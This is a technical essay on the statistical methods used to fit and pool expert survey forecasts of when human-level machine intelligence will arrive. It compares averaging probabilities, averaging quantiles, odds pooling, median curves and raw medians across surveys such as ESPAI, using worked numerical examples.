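The way the curves are pooled probably also limits how far these misfits move the combined date. The pooled curve averages probabilities, not odds, and an odds ratio of 777 at a stated 90% changes the probability by only 10 percentage points. If 15% of all the curves were 10 points too high in the same year, the average would be 1.5 points too high, which would move the 50% date for HLMI by roughly one to three years, judging by the 20%, 50% and 80% points of its curve. But the errors are spread over most of a century, since the 90% answers for HLMI run from 15 years at the 15th percentile to 100 years at the 85th.

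This can't be the whole explanation, because a curve can be further off between the answers than at them. For the person who said 10, 20 and 150 years, the gamma is at 90% in year 35, while a straight line between the last two answers is at about 55%. But some errors will cancel, because a curve that misses a late 90% answer is too high in later years, and one that misses an early 10% answer is too low in earlier years. The timing of the HLMI date also helps, because it is 24 years after the survey, well inside the 10 to 40 years that the fixed-years questions cover. The pooled curve there depends mostly on interpolation between answers.

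In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues drew a curve with LOESS alongside the gamma-based ones. LOESS is a smoothing method that fits a line through everyone's raw answers without assuming a particular family of distributions. The date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was about 2060 and varied little between methods. The LOESS curve was less steep than their main curve, which fits their suspicion that the gamma distribution partly causes the steepness. The pooling rule probably contributes too, because the main curve, which uses the median of the gamma parameters, was also steeper than the curve made by averaging the probabilities.

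The reassurance is weaker for FAOL because the families Adamczewski tried don't include the log-normal. The documentation published with the code (tadamcz, *espai*) lists the gamma, the Weibull, the generalised gamma and two kinds of interpolation. The generalised gamma approaches a log-normal as one of its parameters grows without limit, but nothing in particular would lead an optimiser there. The exact-fit curves don't make up for the omission either, because after the last answer they follow a separate rule that outsiders can't inspect.

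The table above suggests why leaving out the log-normal could matter. Year 93 is 2116, the published FAOL date. Switching from a gamma to a Weibull raises this respondent's chance by then from 26% to 28%, while switching to a log-normal lowers it to 22%. If the whole fixed-years half of the sample behaved like this, the Weibull would raise the pooled curve by about one point and the log-normal would lower it by about two. The FAOL curve is fairly steep before it reaches 50%, so a one-point rise brings the date forward by only a year or two. After 50% it is so flat that a two-point drop could delay the date by up to about 40 years. Adamczewski's finding for the Weibull is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of what a log-normal would do. Adding a log-normal to the public code would be an easy test.

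The fit also matters more when analysts use individual curves instead of the average. The 2016 and 2019 survey teams both ran regressions to see which respondents expect HLMI sooner, using each person's 50% year as the outcome. For someone in the fixed-years group who never gave a probability as high as 50%, that year comes from the tail of the fitted gamma. The error isn't reduced by averaging probabilities across respondents, and a different distribution family could move that person's date by decades.

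## Pooling the fitted curves

Once every respondent has a curve, the analyst has to combine the hundreds or thousands of curves into one. ESPAI does this by averaging everyone's probability at each year, as Grace and colleagues first did with the 2016 answers. Other equally simple rules, applied to the same curves, can give dates decades apart.

Three people are enough to show why. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a curve of the form

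F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the person's median year. Every m years, the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves. Ana's m is 10, Ben's is 30 and Cleo's is 200. These are gamma curves with a shape of 1 and a scale of m / ln 2, so the three scales are about 14, 43 and 289 years. Real respondents' curves vary in shape too, but anyone can check these on a calculator.

### Up the graph or across it

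The three curves can share one graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. One way to average them is to draw a vertical line at some year and take the mean of the three probabilities where it crosses the curves. At year 30, Ana's curve is at 87.5%, Ben's at 50% and Cleo's at 9.9%, which average 49.1%. Doing this at every year gives the mean of probabilities.

The other way is to draw a horizontal line at some probability and read off the year where each of the three curves crosses it. At 50% these years are 10, 30 and 200, which average 80. Doing this at every probability is called quantile averaging.

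Adamczewski calls the two directions vertical and horizontal aggregation. Horizontal aggregation, which averages quantiles, gives a 50% chance by year 80. Vertical aggregation gives 69%, the average of Ana's 99.6%, Ben's 84% and Cleo's 24% for that year. The gap comes from Cleo, whose date is 170 years later than Ben's and could be 17,000 years later, whereas two probabilities can differ by at most 100 percentage points.

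### Five rules on one panel

Write Fᵢ(t) for the i-th person's curve and Qᵢ(p) for the year at which that curve first reaches probability p. Let kᵢ and θᵢ be the shape and scale of the person's fitted gamma. The five rules are then:

| Rule | Pooled curve |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n |
| Median curve | M(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) |
| Quantile averaging | Q̄(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n |
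| Geometric mean of odds | O(t) = (O₁(t) × … × Oₙ(t))^(1/n), with Oᵢ = Fᵢ / (1 − Fᵢ) |
| Median of gamma parameters | the gamma curve with shape median(k₁, …, kₙ) and scale median(θ₁, …, θₙ) |

Quantile averaging gives a year for each probability. The odds rule gives pooled odds O for each year, which convert to a probability of O / (1 + O). For this panel, each expert's odds at year t are 2^(t/m) − 1. At year 30 the odds are 7, 1 and 0.11, and their geometric mean is 0.92, or a probability of 48%.

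The results, in years from the survey, are:

| Rule | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |
| Median curve | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Quantile averaging | 12 | 80 | 266 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7 | 32 | 85 |
| Median of gamma parameters | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |

Four of the five rules put the 50% year within two years of Ben's, partly by luck, because Ana's optimism and Cleo's pessimism roughly cancel near his forecast. The 90% years range from 85 to 348, so a reader who saw only the 50% years would miss most of the difference between the rules.

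Both median rules give Ben's curve here. The three curves never cross, so Ben's is the middle curve at every year, and because all three have the same shape, Ben's also has the middle scale. With more varied curves, the two rules give different results.

Now suppose Cleo answers "never" instead, so that her curve is flat at zero.

| Rule | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 3.6 | 37 | none: the curve levels off at 67% |
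| Median curve | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Quantile averaging | none | none | none |
| Geometric mean of odds | none | none | none |
| Median of gamma parameters | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |

With the mean of probabilities, the 50% date moves by six years and there is no longer a 90% date. One person among n can change the mean probability for any year by at most 1/n. That is 33 percentage points in a panel of three, but only 0.06 points among the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023.

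The median curve doesn't change, because Cleo's was already the latest of the three. The median of the gamma parameters doesn't change either, provided the software represents "never" as an ordinary shape with a very large scale.

Quantile averaging has no year to use for Cleo at any probability, because Cleo's curve is horizontal throughout. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, state that quantile averaging can't be used if any part of a person's curve is horizontal. Entering 100,000,000 years, as ESPAI did for "never" in 2023, avoids this problem but puts the pooled 10%, 50% and 90% dates all about 33 million years away.

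The odds rule fails for a different reason. Cleo's odds are zero, so the product is zero, and the pooled probability stays at zero every year, no matter how confident Ana and Ben become.

### What happens to disagreement

If we pick a respondent at random and then draw an arrival year from that person's curve, the mean of probabilities at t is the chance that the year drawn is no later than t. The mean is therefore the right pooled curve for someone who thinks that exactly one respondent's forecast is correct and has no idea whose.

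Quantile averaging instead corresponds to drawing a percentile at random, say the 37th, and averaging the years at which each person's curve reaches 37%.

Over many draws, both lotteries produce the same average year, namely the average of the respondents' own average years. But quantile averaging spreads the results less. Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, established both facts, and Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives short proofs that also show where the missing spread goes:

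variance of the mean of probabilities = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

variance of quantile averaging ≤ average of the individual variances

The equation follows from the first lottery, where the year drawn varies both because each person is uncertain and because people differ. In the percentile lottery, everyone's year contributes to every draw, so the draws vary only because of individual uncertainty. The standard deviation of an average can't exceed the average standard deviation, and the square of the average standard deviation can't exceed the average variance.

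For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the individual average years are 14, 43 and 289, so both pooled curves have an average of 115 years. The standard deviation is 209 years for the mean of probabilities and 115 for quantile averaging. The equal averages don't help much in choosing a headline date, because surveys publish the median, and the curves' long right tails pull the average far beyond it. The median is 31 years for the mean of probabilities and 80 for quantile averaging.

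In a simpler case, two confident respondents disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Their forecasts are normal distributions with standard deviations of two years, one centered on 2040 and the other on 2080. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with a hump at each date and a standard deviation of about 20 years. Averaging the quantiles gives a single hump at 2060 with a standard deviation of two years, which puts nearly all the probability on a period that both respondents consider almost impossible. If the later forecast were centered on 2140, the hump would move to 2090 and its standard deviation would still be two years. As Cooke points out, the uncertainty from quantile averaging doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are.

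Averaging makes sense when several people read the same thermometer, each with a small personal error. The average reading is then better than a mixture of readings, and the small differences between readers are no reason to widen it. Respondents to AI timelines surveys don't seem to be in that position. Someone who says 2040 and someone who says 2080 may well disagree about how AI research works, and if so, there is little reason to expect the truth to lie at the midpoint.

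*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviews a related property called shape preservation. If the individual curves differ only in location and scale, quantile averaging produces another curve of the same family. The quantile average of three normal curves is therefore normal, and the quantile average of Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's curves is 1 − 2^(−t/80), which has the same form as theirs. The mean of probabilities produces a curve of a different form. For any curve of the panel's form, the 90% year is about 22 times the 10% year. For the mean of probabilities it is about 100 times, because Ana's curve supplies the early part and Cleo's the late part.

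Fakoor and colleagues treat shape preservation as good or bad depending on whether the distribution family reflects a real belief about the world or is only a working assumption. The gamma is only a working assumption in these surveys, so there is little reason to want the pooled curve to be a gamma too.

Quantile averaging also tends to thin the tails. Cleo gives an 18% chance that the event won't happen within 500 years. The mean of probabilities keeps a third of that, about 6%, while quantile averaging leaves 1.3%.

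The mean of probabilities can also give an unstable date when opinion splits into camps. Suppose 100 respondents divide between the 2040 and 2080 forecasts. If 51 are in the early camp, the pooled curve crosses 50% in 2044 and levels off at 51% for about thirty years. If only 49 are, it levels off at 49% and doesn't cross 50% until 2076. Two people changing their minds can therefore move the headline date by 32 years, though the curve as a whole hardly changes. The date is this sensitive because the curve is nearly flat around 50%. The FAOL curve, with its clusters near zero and one, is closer to this situation than the HLMI curve.

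Quantile averaging is stable in that case, since two people out of 100 would move its date by less than a year. But it is sensitive to very large answers. If Cleo's median were 2,000 years instead of 200, quantile averaging would put the 50% date at 680 years, while the mean of probabilities would move only from 31 to 36. Adamczewski rejected quantile averaging for ESPAI because years have a lower limit and no upper one, so the largest answers dominate the average, as they do in the mean replies to the 2023 survey.

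Taking the geometric mean of the years, by averaging their logarithms, reduces the problem. Ana, Ben and Cleo's 50% years pool to 39 instead of 80. But if "never" is entered as 100,000,000, the result is still about 3,100 years, and the number chosen for "never" determines the date.

Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a sloping line as a compromise between the two directions, so that each point on the pooled curve mixes probabilities and years. The average year stays the same, and the variance is always lower than that of the mean of probabilities. The slope is hard to choose for timelines because Taylor and Meng recommend estimating it from past forecasts whose outcomes are known, and nobody has a stock of such forecasts for HLMI.

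### Why the median is the same in both directions

Taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, so the direction of pooling doesn't matter with medians. Adamczewski relied on this in the 2024 reanalysis, calling it "probably" a theorem and asking readers for a proof or a counterexample. Hora, Fransen and colleagues had already shown it under stated conditions in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013).

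The proof is short when the number of respondents is odd. Call any group of more than half of them a majority, and let M(t) be the median curve.

1. M(t) is at least p exactly when a majority of people have Fᵢ(t) ≥ p.
2. A person has Fᵢ(t) ≥ p exactly when their own year for p has already come, which means Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
3. So M(t) is at least p exactly when a majority have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
4. A majority have Qᵢ(p) ≤ t exactly when the median of the Qᵢ(p) is no later than t.

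The first year at which the median curve reaches p is therefore the median of everyone's years for p. This holds even if the curves aren't smooth or don't keep rising. It also holds for "never", if Qᵢ(p) then counts as later than every year. Taylor and Meng extend the result to their sloping lines, which also leave the median unchanged.

With an even number of respondents, the two directions can give slightly different dates, because the median is then the average of two middle values. Suppose Dan, with a median year of 60, joins the panel, so that the middle two curves are Ben's and Dan's. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% date of about 42 years, and averaging their years gives 45. Both results must fall between Ben's and Dan's own 50% dates, so they can't differ by more than those dates do. Among more than a thousand respondents, the two middle dates are normally very close, unless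 the respondents split evenly into camps that leave the two middle people decades apart.

Gruetzemacher's team used the median curve in their 2018 survey, citing Hora and colleagues, and their results give a rough check of the theorem. Each respondent gave the number of years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. If the fitted gamma curves had passed through every answer, the median curve would have matched the median replies, apart from small differences that can arise with an even number of respondents. For AI systems able to do 90% of human tasks, the median replies were 10, 25 and 50 years, and the median curve gives 10.2, 24.8 and 49.4. The match is looser for a single broadly capable system that can do 99% of tasks, where the median reply for 50% was 50 years and the curve gives 56, most likely because the gamma curves didn't fit every answer exactly.

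Adamczewski's preferred analysis of ESPAI also uses the median curve. The reanalysis reports "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean of probabilities, and the only reason it gives for choosing the median is that the two directions agree.

There are two good reasons to hesitate before using the median curve. First, it hides most of the disagreement. In the example with 51 people expecting 2040 and 49 expecting 2080, it is the early camp's curve, which reaches near certainty by 2045 and doesn't show that almost half the respondents think otherwise. Second, a small change in the sample can move it a long way. If two people switched from the early camp to the late one, the median would become the late camp's curve and the 50% date would jump by forty years.

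The other reason is that the median curve can give a period a different probability from the median of the individual forecasts for that period. For example, Ana gives a 12% chance that the event happens between years 30 and 100, Ben 40% and Cleo 19%, so the median answer is 19%. But the median curve rises from 50% to 90% over the same years, which implies 40%. The mean of probabilities has no such conflict. The three answers average 24%, and the pooled curve also rises by 24 points. This is because, under averaging, the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities that people gave to that outcome, a property Neyman (2024) describes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*.

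### Odds, zeros and clipping

The first argument for pooling odds is that the mean of probabilities barely changes when a low forecast becomes much lower. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters say 1% and 10%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops tenfold to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

Neyman gives an example where this is clearly the better behaviour. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly ruled out two beds, but averaging their probabilities gives the third only 50%. The odds rule can be extended to three outcomes by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each bed and rescaling the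 results to add up to 100%, which gives the third bed 95%.

The rule also has an interpretation in terms of evidence. Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms:

ln O(t) = (ln O₁(t) + … + ln Oₙ(t)) / n

In Bayesian reasoning, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, whatever the odds were before. Neyman explains that if all the experts started from the same opinion, the pooled forecast is what someone would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

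Averaging may be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people know that a coin has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Each sees one toss land heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability further from the starting opinion (1/2 for the coin). A timelines survey has no agreed starting opinion about HLMI to push away from. AI researchers also read many of the same papers, so they probably share much of their evidence, which weakens the case for extremizing.

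The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average over the odds rule, even for the simple pair. It considers two experts who say 1% and 10%, with no way to tell which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability calculus gives 5.5%, the plain average. The choice of rule depends on why an expert gives a very low number. An expert with strong evidence for that number deserves a near-veto, but the odds rule gives the same influence to one who is merely overconfident.

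The odds rule gives just as much weight to a forecaster who is nearly certain that the event will have happened. In the panel's results, it had the earliest 90% date, 85 years. By then Ana's odds are about 360 to 1, enough to outweigh Cleo, who still puts the chance at only about 25%. By year 500 the pooled probability that the event hasn't happened is less than one in a million, while Cleo's is 18%.

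A single forecast of 0% or 100% sets the pooled probability to that same value. If one person says 0% and another says 100% for the same year, the formula multiplies zero by infinity and has no answer. Adamczewski found that this rules out the plain version for ESPAI, since at nearly every year many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1. This is partly a rounding problem. Computers store numbers very close to zero far more precisely than numbers very close to one, so they can store 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. Better arithmetic would fix the rounding, but many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves.

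The usual patch is clipping, which statisticians call winsorizing. The analyst picks a limit, say 1%, and treats every lower probability as 1% and every probability above 99% as 99%. With Cleo back at "never", the panel's 50% date under different limits is:

| Clipping limits | 50% year |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 32 |
| 1% and 99% | 54 |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 77 |

Making the limits ten times stricter again would add about another 24 years, and the date would keep getting later with each further step. Cleo said only "never", so her effect on the date depends entirely on the limit the analyst picked. Adamczewski tried clipping the ESPAI curves at odds of roughly 1:10, 1:100 and 1:1000, and concluded that a headline result shouldn't depend on a subjective choice with such a large effect.

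With clipping at about 1:10, the odds rule roughly reproduces the mean of probabilities for both HLMI and FAOL. Between 10% and 90%, the logarithm of the odds rises almost in a straight line with the probability, so averaging one is much like averaging the other. ESPAI's standard rule therefore gives about the same result as pooling odds after raising every forecast below 10% to 10% and lowering every forecast above 90% to 90%. Adamczewski considers that limit extreme, since half the respondents were explicitly asked for their 10% and 90% years. Clipping at 10% also makes the pooled curve start at 10%, even though everyone's probability is zero on the day of the survey.

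Anyone comparing results should also check which quantity an analyst has averaged geometrically. The rule here averages the odds of "by year t" against "later than year t", one year at a time. The logarithmic opinion pool, as Cooke and others apply it to whole distributions, multiplies the densities (the slopes of the curves) and rescales the result. The two methods agree for a yes-or-no question but not for a date. For the original panel, the logarithmic pool gives another curve of the same form, with a median year of 22, ten years earlier than the odds rule gives.

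### Medians of shape and scale

For their 2019 survey, Zhang's team pooled the parameters of the fitted curves instead of the curves themselves. They took the median shape and the median scale and used them to draw a gamma curve. The analysis plan they wrote in advance had specified the mean of the probabilities, which they kept as a check. The reasons they give for switching are simpler computation, less sensitivity to outliers, less tendency for the pooled probabilities to bunch towards the middle, and some evidence of better accuracy.

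The result is a single gamma curve, so it can't have two humps or a long plateau, no matter how divided the respondents are. This helps explain why the curve is steep.

A less obvious problem is that shape and scale only mean something together. A shape of 5 is a forecast of about 20 years if the scale is 4.3, and of about 135 years if the scale is 29. Take five invented respondents:

| Respondents | Shape | Scale | Median year |
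|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 | 29 | 20 |
| Two people | 5 | 4.3 | 20 |
| One person | 6 | 30 | 170 |

Four of the five respondents give a 50% chance by year 20. Taking the median of each gamma parameter separately gives a shape of 5 and a scale of 29, and the curve with those parameters doesn't reach 50% until year 135. No respondent's forecast is close to that. Taking the median of the curves themselves gives a 50% chance by year 20, and averaging the probabilities gives one by about year 25.

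The example is contrived, and with an odd number of respondents, the pooled date must fall between the earliest and latest individual dates. This is because at least one person must have both a shape and a scale at or above the medians, and at least one must have both at or below them. But this limit is weak when individual dates range from a few years to several centuries away.

An answer of "never" can also make the pooled date earlier. If an analyst enters 100,000,000 years for all three of Cleo's answers, the three points lie on one vertical line, and every gamma curve with its median at that year fits them equally well. The curve the optimiser returns then depends on where it starts. If it returned a shape of 10 million and a scale of 10, Cleo would have the smallest scale on the panel. The median scale would fall from Ben's 43 to Ana's 14, and the pooled 50% date would move from 30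 years to 10. An optimiser that starts from ordinary values probably won't return such a curve, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

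## Summaries that skip the fitted curves

An analyst who only wants a date can take a single question, such as the year by which HLMI is 50% likely, and report the median or mean of everyone's replies, without fitting gamma curves or choosing a rule for pooling them. This method assumes no family of distributions, and anyone with the raw answers can check the result by hand. When the answers are years, though, the choice between median and mean can matter more than anything in the previous two sections.

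### Müller and Bostrom's two sets of dates

Müller and Bostrom published both summaries for their 2012–13 survey, in which 170 people gave years for machines able to do most human professions:

| Probability | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 |

The mean and median dates for a 50% chance are 41 years apart. Extreme answers could only pull the mean later, because nobody could pick a year before 2012, but the form allowed any year up to 5000. If one of the roughly 163 people who gave a year for 50% had picked 5000 instead of 2050, the mean would have risen by 18 years and the median would have stayed at 2040.

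The choice of summary can change which group of experts gives the earlier date. The survey covered four groups, including attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The attendees' median was 2040 and the top authors' was 2050, but their means were 2073 and 2072. A few very late answers probably raised the attendees' mean, since their answers were more spread out than the top authors'.

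The median depends on who is in the sample. The overall median is 2040, the same as for the conference attendees, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents, although the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date as "around 2040-2050", a range that includes the medians of all four groups.

### Counting people instead of probabilities

The 2025 AI Digest survey collected forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 for HLMI, which is the median of the forecasters' median predictions. The most comparable ESPAI figure is 2043, the plain median among 2023 respondents who were asked for years, since the 2047 figure comes from averaged curves. The samples still differ a great deal. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest forecasters as fairly junior, with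 very short timelines. The two write-ups also define HLMI differently, one as covering every task and the other as covering every cognitive task, so it isn't clear whether the 2030 forecast includes physical work.

Epoch AI reports that half the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. These are shares of people, but a reader could easily mistake them for a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040. If "expected" means that a person's median year was no later than the stated year, 90% of the forecasters gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2040, and the other 10% gave it less. The average probability could therefore be anything from 45% to 95% for 2040, and from 25% to 75% for 2030.

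Other survey questions asked for a level at the end of 2025, so there was no curve over time to reconstruct. The median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The median shows that the typical forecast was too low, but not whether forecasters had considered $30 billion plausible.

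LEAP's headline figures are also medians of people's median forecasts, unless otherwise stated. In LEAP's eighth wave, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median 50% year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

Murphy and colleagues make an exception for questions where panelists divide 100% between several scenarios, because medians needn't add up to 100%. Suppose one person gives three scenarios 60%, 30% and 10%, a second gives them 10%, 60% and 30%, and a third gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. Averages always add up to 100%, so LEAP uses those instead. On average, experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, 28% to a "slow" one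 and 49% to a "moderate" one.

### The raw ESPAI answers

The 2023 ESPAI data allow a direct comparison between plain summaries and fitted curves. These are the raw HLMI answers, from Adamczewski:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41.2 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
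| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |

Taken literally, the mean of 1,310 years implies a 50% chance of HLMI by the year 3333. Very few people's answers make the mean this high. With about 870 replies, one answer of a million years would account for most of it. None of the replies to this question can have been "never", because a single one, coded as 100,000,000 years, would have raised the mean above 100,000.

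Grace and colleagues also report what the fitted and averaged curves give for each framing separately, so the methods can be set side by side. Each entry is the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI:

| Method | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the raw answers | 20 | 40 |
| Mean of the raw answers | 1,310 | about 35 |
| Fitted gamma curves, averaged | 17 | 34 |

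The 35-year figure comes from drawing a straight line between the mean probabilities for 20 and 40 years. It is only a year away from the fitted result because both methods average probabilities, and fitting curves changes little between two years that the survey asked about. Most of the gap between 34 and 40 years therefore comes from using a mean instead of a median. At 20 years, the 85th percentile is 45 points above the median, while the 15th is 26 points below it. The high answers pull the mean up, so it reaches 50% sooner than the median does.

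When people are asked for years, the fitted curves are needed to supply probabilities to average. The fitted result is still close to the plain median, and the table of raw answers suggests why. About 15% of the replies put the 90% year within 15 years, and about 15% put the 10% year at 20 years or later. The very confident and the very doubtful therefore roughly cancel at around year 20, leaving the average near the middle person's 50%. I can't be sure from these summaries what explains the remaining three-year difference, but round numbers may contribute, because the median stays at exactly 20 as long as fewer than half the replies are below 20 and fewer than half are above it.

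Extreme answers affect the median less than the mean, which matters most in small samples. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people how many years it would take before AI was 90% likely to be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. The median reply was 45 years and the mean was 3,067. One person had answered 60,000, and without that answer the mean would have been 70.

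### Dates that the medians don't reach

Plain medians also make surveys easier to compare, because older ones often published nothing else. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) makes this comparison. Earlier surveys had median dates between 2035 and 2050 for a 50% chance of something like HLMI, while the plain median among ESPAI respondents asked for years was 2057. The surveys' definitions differ, but the medians are calculated the same way.

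In 2016, the respondents who were asked for probabilities gave medians of 1%, 10% and 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. None of these reaches 50%, so this half of the sample has no median date. The same happened with FAOL in 2023, where an analyst can report only that the median respondent put the 50% point more than 50 years away. That is vaguer than a date from the tail of a fitted curve, but it better reflects what people answered.

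At these low probabilities, the median can also fail to reflect a sizeable minority who gave much higher ones. In the 2023 survey, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, a ratio of 15. The means were 34.7% and 12.3%, a ratio of less than 3. Most respondents gave FAOL almost no chance, but at least 15% gave it 30% or more, and the median is not affected by how high those answers were.

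Keeping the framings separate can show where a change came from. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents in 2019, and the group's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Among the 27 people asked for years, the median reply for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which is a slightly earlier date even when counted from 2019. Among the 22 asked for probabilities, the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The delay therefore seems to come from the people asked for probabilities, though both groups are small. The mean reply among those asked for years fell from 453 years to 125, but one person withdrawing an answer of about 9,000 years would be enough to cause that drop.

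### Three summaries of the same respondents

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published medians, means and a median curve built from gamma fits, all from their 2018 survey of conference attendees. The attendees forecast when AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. "Narrow" means that many separate systems could do them between them, and "broad" means that a single system could. Each cell gives the years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance:

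| Milestone | Median replies | Mean replies | Median of gamma curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5, 10, 28.5 | 9, 22, 75 | 3.4, 11.6, 28.4 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10, 25, 50 | 34, 65, 184 | 10.2, 24.8, 49.4 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15, 32.5, 60 | 28, 61, 146 | 16.1, 33.2, 59.5 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25, 50, 99 | 42, 78, 175 | 22.1, 50.4, 96.6 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30, 50, 100 | 58, 106, 219 | 28.3, 56.5, 99.1 |

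The median replies and the median curve are within three years of each other everywhere except at the 50% point for the last milestone. The median reply there is exactly 50 years, a popular round number, for both of the 99% milestones, even though a single system that can do everything should be harder to build than a collection of systems. The fitted curves, which also use each person's 10% and 90% answers, separate the two milestones by six years.

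The means are later throughout, and some of them are in an impossible order, though the medians are not. A single system that can do 90% of tasks would also satisfy the narrow version of the milestone, so the narrow version can't come later, but its mean 50% year is 65, against 61 for the broad one. The mean 90% year is also later for 90% of tasks than for 99% of them (184 against 175, both narrow). The likely cause is a handful of very late answers, combined with the rule that discards anything above 5,000 years as "never". That rule removed answers from 15 people for the 99% milestones but from only six for the narrow 90% one, so some of the most sceptical people are included in the narrow 90% mean but not in the 99% means.

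Readers rarely learn which summary produced a date. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists 50% dates of 2060 from Zhang's team, 2061 from the first ESPAI and 2068 from Gruetzemacher's. The first comes from median gamma parameters and the second from averaged probabilities. The third matches the plain median reply of 50 years. The median curve would have given about 2074, which would keep the three dates in the same order but nearly double the gap between the last two.

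### Three medians from three people

Surveys often put medians for several probabilities together as if they were one forecast. The median row below takes each of its numbers from a different person:

| Respondent | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 40 | 45 |
| Y | 10 | 12 | 90 |
| Z | 30 | 35 | 38 |
| Median | 10 | 35 | 45 |

The row of medians is a valid forecast, because medians stay in order whenever each person's own answers do. But nobody on the panel holds that forecast, and a phrase like "the median expert" suggests that somebody does. Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and that the median expert gives a 75% chance of at least 9%. Those are the median answers to two questions, and they may come from two different experts.

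The same problem affects a range from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' date for advanced AI as 2060, with a 90% confidence interval of 2035 to 2120. The years 2035, 2060 and 2120 are separate medians of the 5%, 50% and 95% answers. Between 32 and 34 people answered each question, so the set of respondents also varied.

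A range made this way leaves out most of the disagreement. Suppose three people each give a four-year range, centred on 2035, 2060 and 2120. The median lower and upper limits are 2058 and 2062, which makes the panel look almost certain. When an odd number of people answer every question, the published range can never be wider than the widest individual range. More than half of the people have a lower limit at or before the median lower limit, and more than half have an upper limit at or after the median upper limit. At least one person must be in both majorities, and that person's range is at least as wide as the published one.

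AI Digest's 2030 and 2040 show how far people's median years differ, but not how unsure each person is. Showing both requires a probability from every respondent for the same years, so individual curves are needed again.

An analyst could also combine the two framings without using fitted curves, by averaging the HLMI medians of 20 and 40 years and reporting 30 years, or 2053. But that date is neither any group's median answer nor the year when any group's average probability reaches 50%.

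## Merging answers to differently framed questions

ESPAI merges answers from respondents asked for years with answers from those asked for probabilities, but it keeps HLMI and FAOL separate. In the 2023 data, the years and probabilities groups differ by 17 years at the 50% point for HLMI, while the 50% points for HLMI and FAOL differ by 69 years.

### Years and probabilities

The 2023 HLMI curve combines answers from 875 people who were asked for years and 837 who were asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged each group's answers separately, the first group's curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the second group's after 34 years (2057). The published combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years (2047).

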